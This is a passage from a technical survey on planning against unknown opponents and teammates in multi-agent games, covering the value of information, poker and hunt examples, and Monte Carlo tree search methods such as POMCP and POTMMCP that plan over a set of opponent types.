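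Either type could have produced any of these sequences, so the agent can never be certain which type it faces, even though it predicts every move correctly once the punishment has begun. The theorem of Albrecht and colleagues covers only what will happen, not what the other player would have done if the agent had acted differently.

Learning an opponent's whole strategy takes more. Ganzfried gives a sufficient condition for it in repeated games against an opponent whose strategy is fixed. The agent needs a set of its own strategies that meets two requirements:

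- Together, the strategies identify the opponent: no two opponent strategies produce the same observation probabilities against every strategy in the set.
- The agent keeps using each of them, in a share of games that does not shrink to zero.

The agent's belief then concentrates on the opponent's true strategy with probability one. The agent may pick its strategies at random or in response to what it has seen. But Ganzfried warns that reaching all of the opponent's decision points isn't enough, because the agent must also receive observations that reveal what the opponent does there. He adds that an agent that always plays a best response to its current model may fail to collect this information.

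A variation on the poker game shows how this can happen. Suppose the opponent folds to nine bets in ten, whatever its card, and is one of two types that differ only in how they respond to a check. The passive type never bets, and the eager type always does. The agent believes with probability 0.95 that it faces the passive type. With a King, betting earns 1.1 on average. Checking, and calling if the opponent bets, earns 1 against the passive type and 2 against the eager one, for an average of 1.05. Betting is also better with the Queen and the Jack. An agent that always plays the best response to its current belief therefore bets every time. It never sees a response to a check, so its belief stays at 0.95 however many hands it plays. If the opponent is eager, then each time the agent holds the King, it earns 0.9 less on average than it would by checking.

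Checking once with the King would reveal the opponent's type and lower the agent's expected payoff by only 0.05. There is a 5 percent chance that the opponent turns out to be eager, in which case the agent gains 0.9 in each later hand with a King. The expected gain is therefore 0.045 per later hand with a King, so two such hands are enough to make up for the loss.

### When a costly test pays for itself

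The bluffing test is more expensive. After a bet, the agent with the Queen has a belief of 0.6 that the opponent is a bluffer and 0.2 that the card is a Jack. If it folds, it loses the one unit it put in the pot. If it calls, it wins 2 against a Jack and loses 2 against a King:

0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.2

Folding is better than calling by 0.2. In the current hand, calling is better than folding only if the chance that the opponent holds a Jack is above one quarter. A bluffer who bets holds a Jack one time in three, so the probability that the opponent is a bluffer must be above 0.75.

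Playing the best response to the most likely type can therefore be a mistake. At a belief of 0.6 that the opponent is a bluffer, the agent would lose money by calling, even though that is the best response to a bluffer, because calling against an honest player loses so much. Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games*, found the same problem in a pursuit game with an evader of unknown type. One of their controllers classified the evader and used the response trained against that type. Another learned from rewards alone which response to use at each moment. The second earned more, and it often used a response that didn't match the evader's true type. Training the classifier on games that resulted from its own choices improved its accuracy and its return but didn't close the gap. Another possible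 cause, according to Kalanther and colleagues, is that switching between responses can lead to situations that a response wasn't trained on.

A call in poker may still be worthwhile for what it reveals. With probability 0.2 the agent sees a Jack and knows that it faces a bluffer. From then on it should call the bluffer's bets, because calling loses two thirds of a unit on average and folding loses one. The bluffer bets in three hands out of four, so the agent saves 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25 per hand. If it sees a King instead, its belief returns to 0.5 and it keeps folding. The information from the call is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 for every later hand of the same kind, and four such hands recover the extra 0.2 that the call loses on average.

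This calculation ignores what the agent would learn from later hands anyway. If the opponent also bets in the next two hands, the agent's belief that it faces a bluffer rises to 0.77, and calling becomes profitable without any test. Computing the best plan over all possible sequences accounts for this. With four hands to come and no discounting, an agent that folds now and plays optimally afterwards gains about 0.09 compared with never calling, while one that calls now gains only about 0.02. Waiting is better here because even an agent that folds sees how often the opponent bets.

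### Why an optimal planner needs no exploration bonus

Dearden, Friedman and Andre (1999), in *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration*, describe the value of information as the expected improvement in future decisions that comes from what exploration reveals. A Bayes-optimal planner doesn't have to calculate this separately. Let b be the current belief, R(b, a) the expected reward of action a, and b_o the belief after observation o. The value of an action is

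Q(b, a) = R(b, a) + γ · Σ_o Pr(o | b, a) · max Q(b_o, a′)

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Because this maximum comes after the observation, the agent can choose differently depending on what it sees, and an informative action gets credit for every later decision it improves. An observation that would change no later decision adds nothing.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*, works out a small example with no other players. An agent has three pulls on two slot machines. The first pays 1 with probability 0.5. The second pays 1 with an unknown probability, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Both are worth 0.5 on the first pull. If the agent tries the unknown machine and wins, its estimate for that machine rises to 2/3, so the two remaining pulls are worth 4/3. If it loses, it switches to the known machine and expects 1 from the remaining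 pulls. The total is

0.5 × (1 + 4/3) + 0.5 × (0 + 1) = 5/3

An agent that stays with the known machine earns 1.5 on average. The difference of 1/6 is the value of information, which follows from the ordinary planning equation without an added bonus.

In the same example, a shorter planning horizon makes the information less valuable. It is worth only 1/12 with two pulls left and nothing with one. In poker, an agent that plans only to the end of the current hand compares −1.2 with −1 and folds, however many hands it will play afterwards. For this reason, Albrecht and colleagues say that explicit exploration may still be worthwhile when a planner can look only a few steps ahead, or when it learns new types during play. A long horizon doesn't help if the planner keeps its belief fixed in the futures it simulates, as the original version of HBA did, because its calculations then leave out future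 learning and give information no value.

In some games, the agent must test its opponent to guarantee a win. Asta and Avni (2026), in *Playing Against a Partially-Known Opponent*, study games in which the players move a single token on a graph. The opponent follows one of several known strategies, called colours, and all moves are visible. In one example, the agent starts at a junction with two routes to its goal. A Blue opponent blocks one route, and a Red opponent blocks the other. If the agent chooses a route immediately, it has no guarantee of reaching the goal. It can instead first move the token to a third position, where Blue and Red have to make different moves, then return to the junction and take the open route. This strategy needs memory because the agent must act differently on its second visit to the junction.

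Asta and Avni also give a game without such a position. There the agent can't guarantee a win, and if both colours are equally likely, it wins at most half the time. Deciding whether the agent can guarantee a win against every colour is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. This is still easier than for partial-information games in general, because each move by the opponent can only rule out colours. A fixed plan therefore leads to relatively few combinations of position and remaining colours.

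### Methods that explore deliberately

When full planning takes too much computation, an agent needs a simpler way to decide when to try informative actions. Carmel and Markovitch (1997), in *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, added an exploration strategy to an agent that learns a model of its opponent. This improved the agent's results significantly in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Carmel and Markovitch (1998), in *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally*, then replaced the single model with a distribution over several. Their agent judges each action by its long-run effect on both its payoff and its knowledge of the opponent. They found that this did better than other ways of exploring in the same game. In further work from 1999, they studied opponents that were simple deterministic machines.

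Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, start from the full planning equation and propose two approximations. The first looks one step ahead. It works out which beliefs an action could lead to, then assumes the belief never changes again. The four-hand calculation for the poker call did this, and it overvalued the call because it ignored later evidence. The second approximation estimates how much the agent would gain from learning an action's true value exactly. That gain is zero unless the knowledge would change the agent's choice. The agent adds the average gain to each action's expected value and picks the action with the highest total.

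The second method is usually faster, but it assumes that a single try reveals everything. For the poker types, it would assume that a call exposes any bluffer, and so put the probability of exposing one at 0.6. The actual probability is 0.2, so the method would make the information look three times as valuable as it is.

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier tested both Bayesian methods in a game in which two players each choose one of three actions and always receive the same reward. Two combinations of actions give 10 on average and one gives 2. If the players aim for different 10s, each loses 20, and every other combination gives nothing. The players don't know the rewards at the start. Earlier methods that push players towards the best outcome reached one of the 10s in virtually all of the 30 runs, but they incurred so many penalties on the way that the Bayesian methods both earned significantly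 more total discounted reward. With a discount factor of 0.95, the method based on exact values reached a 10 in 25 runs, and the one-step method did so in 14.

With a discount of 0.75, however, a general learning algorithm called WoLF-PHC earned more than the method based on exact values. In every run, both players were learners of the same kind and could see each other's actions, so the experiment provides little evidence about fixed types in a partly hidden game.

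Thompson sampling is even simpler. The agent draws one type at random according to its belief and plays the best response to that type. If it assigns a probability of 0.6 to the opponent being a bluffer, it calls 60 percent of the time, and it calls less often as it sees more evidence that the opponent is honest. In Ganzfried's poker experiment, a version of this method earned slightly less than a best response to the full belief distribution.

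Thompson sampling does not account for how long the game will last, so it would call just as often in the last hand, when the information is no longer useful. It also only chooses actions that are a best response to at least one type. In the hunt with one prey on each side, it would therefore pick a side at random and never take the extra step to see which way the partner goes.

Some designers separate testing from play. In *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024), a mediator tries to guide ten learning agents towards a desired outcome without knowing which of several models describes how they learn. For the first 30 steps, it takes actions chosen to identify the model, and then it uses what it has found to steer the agents. These planned tests identified the model more efficiently than random noise did. The agents also ended up closer to the desired outcome, and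 the results were competitive with those of a mediator that knew the model from the start.

### Tests that change the other player

A bad pull in the slot machine example wastes only one turn, but another player may respond to a test for the rest of the game. Albrecht and Stone cite a 1999 warning by Carmel and Markovitch that an agent ignores this risk when it occasionally acts at random. Albrecht and Stone also describe a planner for goal recognition that weighs an action's risk, its expected success and the uncertainty it removes.

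Permanent punishment is the extreme case. Suppose both players earn 3 points per round when they cooperate and 1 when they both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5. The agent considers the patient and strict types equally likely. A test defection earns it 2 extra points in the current round, but with probability (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3 it also sets off permanent defection, which lowers the agent's payoff from 3 to 1 in every later round. With 20 rounds left after the test, the expected loss is 0.3 × 2 × 20 = 12 points, compared with a gain of 2.

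The information does little to make up for this. While ten or more rounds remain after the current one, cooperation is the best response to both types, so knowing the type wouldn't change what the agent should do. Knowing it helps only near the end, when the agent should defect earlier against the patient type than against the strict one. If the test triggers the punishment, the information is useless, because the best response to permanent defection is the same for both types. A planner that accounts for the other player's future responses won't run this test, but one that adds a fixed bonus for reducing uncertainty, or occasionally defects at random, may trigger the punishment in the first few rounds.

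## Planning moves by tree search over possible types

To choose a good move, a planner has to consider how the other player may respond, what the planner will then observe and what it should do next. The number of possible futures grows quickly. In the two-predator hunt, a player has five actions and about seven million possible observations, so a single step can lead to as many as 35 million cases. Monte Carlo tree search simulates a sample of futures instead of listing them all, and uses most of its simulations on the moves that have worked best so far.

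### Monte Carlo tree search

Take first a game in which one agent acts alone and sees everything. The planner builds a tree whose root is the current state and whose branches lead to states that may follow. For each action at each node, it records how often it has tried the action and the average return that followed. It starts with only the root and repeats four steps:

1. From the root, move down the tree, choosing actions by the recorded numbers and letting a simulator pick the next state, until the simulation reaches a state that is not in the tree.
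2. Add that state as a new node.
3. Play on from there by a simple rule, such as random moves, until the game ends or discounting makes further rewards negligible. This stage is a rollout.
4. Go back up the path and update the count and average of every action the simulation took inside the tree.

The choice in the first step has to balance two needs. The planner should look more closely at actions that seem good, but an action may seem bad only because its first few simulations were unlucky. The usual rule, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), picks the action with the highest value of

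Q(s, a) + c · √( log N(s) / N(s, a) )

Q(s, a) is the average return of action a in state s, N(s, a) is the number of times the planner has tried a in s, and N(s) is the number of visits to s. The constant c sets how much the planner explores. Suppose c is 1 and a node has had 100 visits. One action has averaged 0.6 over 90 tries, and another has averaged 0.5 over 10. Their scores are 0.83 and 1.18, so the planner tries the second action again. Each further try shrinks the second term of that action's score, and if its average stays at 0.5, the planner returns to the first action.

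The early averages mostly reflect random play. As the search finds better moves lower in the tree, it repeats them more often, and the averages near the root move towards the value of playing well. With a suitable c, they converge to the optimal values. The planner can stop at any time and play the action that looks best, which suits a game with a time limit on each move.

### Drawing a type for each simulation

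If another player's type is known, the simulator can include that player's policy. If not, the planner can draw a type from its current belief at the start of each simulation. Barrett, Stone and Kraus (2011) did this in *Empirical Evaluation of Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Pursuit Domain*, using a hunt where everything is visible. Four predators must surround one randomly moving prey on a grid whose opposite edges join up. The planning agent controls one predator, and the other three follow one of four known behaviours.

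On a 20 by 20 grid, the planner took 27.83 steps on average to complete a capture when its three partners all followed one of these four behaviours and it had to work out which. It took 26.14 steps when it knew the behaviour from the start. In the planner's place, a predator that merely copied its partners took 173.46. When each partner could follow a different behaviour, which makes 64 possible teams, the planner took 20.19 steps, compared with 96.32 for a predator that picked one of the four behaviours at random and followed it.

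Barrett and colleagues could compare tree search with an exact solution only on a five-by-five grid. Computing the best response to one known kind of partner took about 12 hours on a computing cluster, and the resulting policy caught the prey in 5.19 steps. Tree search took less than a minute per episode and needed 5.50 steps. The exact method was infeasible on a ten-by-ten grid because five agents can occupy 100⁵ combinations of cells.

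### A tree of histories

In a partly hidden game, the agent doesn't know which state it is in, so it can't plan with a tree of states. Silver and Veness solved this for a single agent with Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning (POMCP). Each node in POMCP's search tree stands for a history of the agent's own actions and observations, and each branch adds one action and one observation. The agent always knows its own history, so it knows where it is in the tree.

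Each simulation begins by drawing a full state from the particles that represent the current belief. The simulator uses this state to produce rewards and observations, but the rule that chooses the agent's actions uses only the numbers stored at the history. Over many simulations, the average return for each action weights each hidden state by its probability under the belief. In the poker hand where the agent holds the Queen and faces a bet, the opponent has a Jack in about one simulation in five and a King in the rest, so the average return of a call approaches the −1.2 calculated earlier.

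The search also needs no separate step to update beliefs at future nodes. Only simulations in which the opponent holds a Jack can reach the history "called and saw a Jack", so the averages at that node already reflect the updated belief. A search that extends into later hands therefore accounts for the value of information. When the real observation arrives, the planner makes the node for the new history the root, takes the particles stored there as its new belief, and discards the other branches.

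Silver and Veness proved that the values in the tree converge to optimal values as the number of simulations grows, if the belief at the root is correct. They also ran POMCP on much larger problems than earlier planners could handle. In one, a robot on an 11-by-11 grid must find out which of 11 rocks are valuable and collect those. With some built-in advice about which actions to prefer, POMCP did as well with four seconds of computation as a leading offline planner did with about 1,000.

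The largest problem POMCP was tested on, with roughly 10⁵⁶ states, is a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only a small part of the maze. POMCP scored over 300 points on average with the same kind of advice, compared with 230 for a method that used the same beliefs and rollouts but built no tree. The four ghosts are effectively other players, and POMCP could predict them because its simulator contained the rule they follow. An agent that faces unknown agents has several possible rules to consider and has to search without knowing which is right.

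### One simulation of POTMMCP

The planner that Schwartz, Kurniawati and Hutter tested in the hunting, driving and pursuit games extends POMCP to this case. It is called POTMMCP (Partially Observable Type-based Meta Monte-Carlo Planning). Schwartz and Kurniawati (2023) presented an earlier version, BAPOSGMCP, in *Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning for Type-Based Reasoning*.

POTMMCP uses two sets of policies. The first set, the types, is used to predict what the other player will do. The second contains policies that the planning agent could follow itself, and the search uses them to decide which of the agent's own actions to focus on. In a game where all players have the same role, the two sets can be the same. In the pursuit game, an evader can't use a pursuer's policy, so the designer has to supply separate sets.

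A single simulation goes as follows:

1. Draw a triple (s, θ, h) from the particles at the root: a state, a type for the other player and that player's history. Then draw one of the planning agent's own policies, π, favouring those that do well against θ. This policy is the adviser for the current simulation.
2. At each node, choose the planning agent's action with a rule called PUCT, given below.
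3. Draw the other player's action from type θ after history h. Give both actions to the simulator, which returns the next state, the reward and an observation for each player. Add the other player's action and observation to h, and follow the branch for the planning agent's own action and observation.
4. When the simulation reaches a history that is not in the tree, add a node for it. Ask the adviser for two things: the probability it would give to each action there, and its estimate of the return from that point on. The first becomes the new node's action prior, and the second takes the place of a rollout.
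5. Go back up the path. At each node, the return is the reward at that step plus γ times the return from the next node. Update the counts and averages, and keep the simulated triple as a particle at the history it reached.
6. At each node on the path, move the action prior a little towards the adviser's probabilities.

The planner repeats this until its time runs out. It then plays the action it has tried most often at the root.

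PUCT picks the action with the highest value of

Q(h, a) + c · [ (1 − λ) · P(a | h) + λ / |A| ] · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a))

Here h is the planning agent's own history, Q(h, a) the average return of action a, P(a | h) the action prior, and |A| the number of actions. As with UCB, the second term shrinks as the planner tries the action more often. Unlike in UCB, it is also proportional to the prior, so the planner first tries the actions its advisers recommend. The constant λ blends in an equal share for every action. Without it, an action the advisers gave zero probability would get no bonus, and the planner might never try it. Schwartz and colleagues set c to 1.25 and λ to 0.5, and rescaled the average returns to a common range.

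Programs that use PUCT for chess or Go set the prior once, when they add a node, because a chess position is fully visible. A node in POTMMCP stands for a belief. When the planner adds the node, it has only one particle there, and so the advice reflects only one type. If that particle contained a partner heading left, for example, the prior will point left. The sixth step corrects this with a running average over all the simulations that pass through the node:

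P(a | h) ← P(a | h) + [ π(a | h) − P(a | h) ] / N(h)

As the number of visits grows, the prior approaches a mixture that weights each type by the belief in it at that history.

### Why the types share one tree

Each simulation assumes a specific type, but the planner stores the results for all types in one tree. This prevents the plan from relying on knowledge the agent won't have. If two simulations with different types give the agent the same observations, they end at the same node, where the agent must have a single plan for both.

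A simpler method is to solve the game separately for each type and average the resulting values, weighted by the belief, but this ignores the benefit of gathering information about the type. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System*, point out that this method is the same as QMDP, a well-known shortcut for POMDPs that assumes all uncertainty disappears after the next move. In the earlier example with one prey on each side, the agent could spend a step moving to a spot from which it sees its partner leave, which is worth 0.99. If it stood still instead, it would see nothing and have to guess, for an average of 0.495. Averaging over separate solutions gives 0.99 to both actions, since an agent that knew its partner's type would choose the correct side after either.

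The shortcut may do well when the type soon becomes obvious anyway. Barrett and colleagues used it for their exact method when the partners' type was unknown, and reported good results in their fully visible hunt. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) also averages over separate searches in its planner for mixed-motive games. In each round, the planner draws goals for the other players from its belief and runs a tree search with PUCT. It then chooses the action with the best average value over the rounds. If each search treats the goals it drew as known, the average leaves out the value of learning them.

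### Choosing the adviser

POTMMCP uses a meta-policy to choose the policy that guides its search. For each type of the other player, the meta-policy assigns a probability to each of the planning agent's own policies. To build the meta-policy, the designer simulates games for every pairing of policies and records the average returns in a payoff table.

In a made-up example from the hunt, the partner is either a type that goes left or a type that goes right. The planning agent has three policies, one of which is to wait to see where the partner goes and then follow. The entries are the planning agent's average returns.

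| Planning agent's policy | Partner goes left | Partner goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Go right | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Wait and follow | 0.7 | 0.6 |

A greedy meta-policy always picks the highest entry in the column, which is "go left" for the first type and "go right" for the second. Suppose the agent considers both types equally likely. Half of the simulations are then guided by "go left" and half by "go right", and none by "wait and follow". But if the agent had to commit to one policy at this belief, waiting would be best, earning 0.65 on average compared with 0.6 for going left and 0.55 for going right. The greedy rule never selects waiting because it chooses a policy as if the type were known. Schwartz and Kurniawati give this as one of two weaknesses; the other is that the payoffs are averages over whole games, and the policy that is best from the first move may not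 be the best one halfway through.

They therefore proposed a softer rule, the softmax. If U(π, θ) is the payoff of policy π against type θ, the meta-policy gives π the probability

σ(π | θ) = exp( U(π, θ) / τ ) / Σ_π′ exp( U(π′, θ) / τ )

The temperature τ sets how strongly the rule favours high payoffs. Near zero it becomes greedy, and when τ is very large all policies become equally likely. Schwartz and colleagues used 0.25 in their main experiments, so a policy whose payoff is higher by 0.2 gets about 2.2 times the probability. In the example, this gives:

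| Planning agent's policy | Partner goes left | Partner goes right | Average at equal belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Go right | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Wait and follow | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

If each policy puts all its probability on its own first move, the last column is also the action prior at the start of the hunt. The greedy rule would give 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

The difference affects which moves the search tries. Suppose the root has had 16 visits: eight for left with an average of 0.6, seven for right with 0.55, and one for waiting with 0.4. With the softmax prior, the PUCT scores for left, right and waiting are 0.79, 0.76 and 1.18, so the planner tries waiting again. With the greedy prior, they are 0.83, 0.81 and 0.82, so it goes left again. Because λ adds an equal share to each move's prior, the planner would soon try waiting again even with the greedy prior,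 but it would spend more visits on the other moves first.

Building the table takes little computation compared with training a new policy to guide the search. Five policies make 25 pairings, so running 1,000 games for each means simulating 25,000 games. Each game took less than a second in these environments, so the whole table takes at most about seven hours on one processor, or much less on several. It would take longer if a type were slow to run, for example because it uses search. In that case, Schwartz and colleagues suggest running fewer games or training a fast network to imitate the type.

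### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Schwartz and colleagues proved that POTMMCP's plan approaches the Bayes-optimal one as the number of simulations grows. The planner stops a simulation at the depth where the discount γᵈ falls below a small number ε. The theorem states that the value at the root then converges in probability to within

ε / (1 − γ)

of the optimal value, under these conditions:

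- The other player's policy comes from the known type set with the known prior, and does not change.
- The exploration constant c is large enough, for instance above R_max / (1 − γ), where R_max is the largest reward for one step.
- Every action has a positive prior at every history, which any λ above zero ensures.

After N visits, the remaining bias is of the order of log N / N.

The proof starts from the result that a game with fixed types and a known prior is a POMDP. It then shows that drawing a triple at the root and simulating both players produces each history with the same probability as sampling from that POMDP. Finally, it replaces UCB with PUCT in the analysis by Silver and Veness. This step relies on an earlier proof that, after enough visits, PUCT's loss from trying bad actions has the same upper bound as UCB's, as long as PUCT gives no action a prior of zero.

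With the experiments' settings, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted error is 1. That is the most reward a predator can get for helping to catch all three prey, so the bound alone guarantees nothing useful in that game. But the cut-off causes no error in these games, because it would come only after 459 steps and no episode lasts longer than 100.

The belief at the root is a more serious limitation, because more simulations improve the plan for the planner's current particles without correcting them. If none of the particles contains the partner's real type, a longer search only improves the plan for the wrong partner. The theorem also doesn't cover how close the planner gets in 20 seconds, so only experiments can show whether the method is useful at realistic speeds.

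### The experiments

Schwartz and colleagues tested the planner in four settings, playing both roles in the pursuit game:

| Game | States | Types | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2.7 × 10⁸ | 4 | 50 |
| Pursuit and evasion | 2.3 × 10⁷ | 4 | 100 |
| Hunt with two predators | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 5 | 50 |
| Hunt with four predators | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 5 | 50 |

In the four-predator hunt, catching a prey takes three predators. For each setting, the planner had 0.1, 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move and ran for at least 400 episodes or 48 hours of computation, whichever came first.

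They compared POTMMCP with two reference points. The lower one is an agent that uses the meta-policy and the prior to pick one of its policies at the start, then follows it to the end without beliefs or search. The upper one is an agent that is told the other player's type and follows whichever available policy does best against it. This is only an approximate upper bound, since a planner could find a better response than any policy in the set.

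The main baseline was I-POMCP-PF, which Schwartz and colleagues adapted from Kakarlapudi and colleagues' planner in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with Communication in Open Multiagent Systems* (2022). The original planner was for teams whose members come and go, such as robots that fight a wildfire and have to leave when they run out of supplies, and it included messages between team members. Schwartz and colleagues removed the messages and added a belief over several types. I-POMCP-PF updated its beliefs in the same way as POTMMCP but chose actions in the tree with UCB. One version evaluated new nodes by random rollouts, and the other used the value estimates of the meta-policy's advisers.

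With equal time per move, POTMMCP earned more than both versions in every environment. In two of them, given enough time, it matched the agent that knew the type. With 20 seconds per move, it searched about 13 steps ahead, compared with about five for I-POMCP-PF. The extra depth mattered most for the evader, which has to choose among many routes early on and finds out only much later whether the pursuer will spot it.

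The older planner did worse with the advisers' value estimates than with random rollouts, even though the estimates came from trained policies. Schwartz and colleagues attribute this to how little the estimates differ between actions. A competent policy can usually make up for a wasted step, so a poor action may lower the estimate only by the discount for one step. For example, the better action might be worth 0.8 and the worse one 0.792. If the returns of single simulations have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average of 2,500 simulations still has a typical error of 0.008, as large as the gap. UCB compares the actions' values using only these noisy averages. PUCT also uses the adviser's action probabilities, which favour the better action even when the gap in value is tiny.

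Silver and Veness had a similar problem with a version of the game Battleship, in which the agent fires at hidden ships. Using a search tree was only slightly better than using plain rollouts. They attributed this to small differences between actions and large variation in the returns.

An action prior can also favour bad actions, and the planner then needs extra time to overcome it. To test how much the choice of policy for the prior matters, Schwartz and colleagues replaced the meta-policy with each single policy in turn. The best single policy did about as well as the meta-policy, but the worst usually did much worse, and there was no obvious way to tell in advance which policies would do well. Among the meta-policies, the softmax had the highest average over all the environments, but its lead over the greedy and uniform versions was not statistically significant. Changing λ made little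 difference.

With 15 types in the driving and pursuit games, the planner still did significantly better than the agent that followed one policy from the start. The planner also improved with more time per move.

In these tests, the planner had very good policies to guide its search. In the driving and pursuit games, its set included, for each type, a policy trained as a best response to it. In the hunts, the set included a copy of each partner's policy, which had learned by playing with copies of itself. The search mainly had to work out which policies to follow and when to combine or improve on them. The results are weaker evidence of how the planner would perform in a game where the designer has plausible types but no good responses to them.

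### Planners for nested reasoning and many players

*Towards Scalable and Robust Decision Making in Partially Observable, Multi-Agent Systems* (Schwartz, 2023) summarises I-NTMCP, which applies tree search to players that reason about each other. I-NTMCP keeps a separate tree for each level of reasoning, and each tree predicts the other player's moves for the level above. The search builds only the parts of the other player's model that matter for the planning agent's current belief. It found substantially better policies than I-POMDP Lite, one of the fastest earlier solvers, in some cases more than 50 times faster, and it could plan in a game with over 88,000 states. But it assumes that the other player reasons at one particular level, while POTMMCP can plan under uncertainty about the other player's level if there is a type for each level.

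With many players, the number of joint actions becomes the main difficulty. *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (Eck, Shah and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with a method taken from opinion polls. Its tree search models only a sample of the other players and extrapolates from it to the rest.

Zhu and Lin compared 13 planners in a game with up to 50 agents. Each agent crosses a grid to a goal the others don't know, and the planning agent treats every possible goal of another agent as a type. All positions and moves are visible. The table shows average path lengths against a mixture of agents that mostly head for their own goals. A collision counts as the maximum length, which is 48 steps with four agents, 144 with 20 and 256 with 50.

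| Planner | 4 agents | 20 agents | 50 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search through all joint actions | 8.3 | Too slow | Too slow |
| Monte Carlo tree search with PUCT | 11.7 | 56.0 | 119.3 |
| Monte Carlo tree search with UCB | 12.5 | 59.2 | 120.5 |
| Enhanced safe agent | 8.4 | 35.5 | 74.6 |

The safe agent looks only one step ahead. It rules out every move that could lead to a collision, then takes the remaining move that brings it closest to its goal. The enhanced version also walks around agents that have stopped for a long time. It did nearly as well as the full search with four agents, and far better than Monte Carlo tree search with 50, where sampling covers only a tiny fraction of the joint actions. Its advantage depends on collisions being very costly and on the agent seeing everyone it might hit. A driver with a narrow view cannot rule out every collision this way.

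PUCT had only a small advantage over UCB in Zhu and Lin's experiments, whereas Schwartz and colleagues found a larger one. Zhu and Lin took their action prior from an equilibrium plan, which assumes that the other agents will follow the same plan, but the agents in their experiments did not. POTMMCP, the method of Schwartz and colleagues, takes its prior from policies whose performance against each type the designer has measured. How much PUCT helps seems to depend on how well the prior fits the players the agent actually meets.

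### Where the method stops working

All these planners need a simulator of the game. POTMMCP's simulator must return the next state, the rewards and every player's observation for any combination of actions, so the designer has to know what the other player can see as well as how it behaves. Errors in the simulator cause errors in both the belief and the plan.

The tree also requires a limited number of distinct observations. If observations are continuous, like the readings of a distance sensor, two simulations almost never produce the same one. Each simulation then starts a new branch just below the root, and no history further down gets enough visits for a reliable average. The simple particle filter also fails, because it relies on exact matches. Schwartz and colleagues leave continuous states, actions and observations to future work. *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic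 Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* (2024) presents a tree search with particle beliefs that can handle continuous and mixed state spaces, but it looks for game-theoretic strategies and does not use a known set of types.

Planning time also limits tree search. At 20 seconds per move, a 50-step hunt takes nearly 17 minutes. That pace is acceptable in a board game but too slow in traffic. Silver and Veness could run hundreds of thousands of simulations per second with simple simulators. When each type is a neural network, the planner must also run that network at every simulated step, so it has time for fewer simulations.

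Every simulation also starts from one of the particles at the root, and with a tenth of a second per move, POTMMCP has only about ten particles. The designer therefore has to divide a fixed amount of time between searching from the current belief and making that belief more accurate.

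## Choosing the set of types, and what happens when the true one is missing

A planning agent can only anticipate behaviour that some type in its set describes. The designer therefore has to decide which behaviours to include, how many the agent can track, and what it should do if none fits.

### Where types come from

An expert can write the types by hand. *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (2022) describes three hand-written partners for a partly hidden pursuit game on a five-by-five grid. The first always moves towards the prey, even if something is in the way. The second computes the shortest path to the prey, allowing for the planning agent's position, and the third tries to surround the prey. The planning agent's real partner was always one of these three. Over 96 trials, the agent gradually identified which one and did almost as well as Perseus, an established POMDP solver.

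Types can also be learned from records of past play. In their survey, Albrecht and Stone describe work from 2013 in which Barrett and colleagues adapted decision trees learned from earlier teammates to new teammates. They also describe a 2003 method by Rovatsos and colleagues that builds its set of types as it goes along. For each new agent, the method either finds the closest existing type or adds a new one, up to a fixed number of types.

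An algorithm can also generate types from the rules of the game. Albrecht and colleagues used three such generators for games in which two players repeatedly choose between two actions:

- The first makes players that aim for a particular sequence of joint actions. If the other player deviates, some of them punish it for a while, some punish it forever, and some simply start again from a random point in the sequence.
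- The second breeds decision trees that respond to the other player's last three actions.
- The third breeds small neural networks, which can also randomise.

When breeding types, the researchers rewarded each candidate for differing from the others as well as for its payoff, because the decision trees otherwise tended to become nearly identical. Schwartz and colleagues also generated their types for the hunt, driving and pursuit games, varying either the random seed or the training opponent to make them different.

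A type can also be a learning algorithm that fits a model to the other player's moves during the game. This protects the agent against behaviour the designer didn't foresee, but the learner starts with no knowledge, so it may need many observations before its predictions are useful.

### Coverage and cost

The agent has to compute every type's prediction at every step, and the number of plausible types can grow very quickly with the size of the game. With several other players, the number of combinations of types grows even faster. If each of three teammates can independently be any of ten types, there are 1,000 possible teams. Albrecht and colleagues advise designers to avoid types that mostly act alike, since these lead to nearly the same simulated futures and waste time and memory.

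But some small differences between types change the best reply. Suppose the planning agent holds the Queen and faces a bet from an opponent who always bets with the King and bets with a fraction x of its Jacks. The chance that the bet comes from a Jack is x / (1 + x). Calling is better than folding when this chance is above one quarter, which happens when x is above one third. The agent should therefore fold against a type that bluffs with 30 percent of its Jacks and call against types that bluff with 36, 50 or 100 percent. For this decision, the set needs closely spaced values of x near one third and can be coarse elsewhere.

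Using evenly spaced copies of a type quickly takes a lot of computation. If a driver's behaviour depends on preferred speed, following distance and willingness to give way, ten values for each make 1,000 copies.

### Types with adjustable parameters

Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, replace these copies with a single type whose parameters the agent estimates during play. The agent keeps a belief over the types and, for each type, one current estimate of its parameters. After each action it observes, it does the following:

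1. Choose which types' estimates to revise.
2. Revise those estimates to fit the observed behaviour better.
3. If a type's memory depends on its parameters, bring the memory into line with the new values. This may mean running the type again from the start of the game.
4. Multiply the belief in each type by the probability that the type, with its current estimate, gives to the observed action. Then rescale the beliefs.

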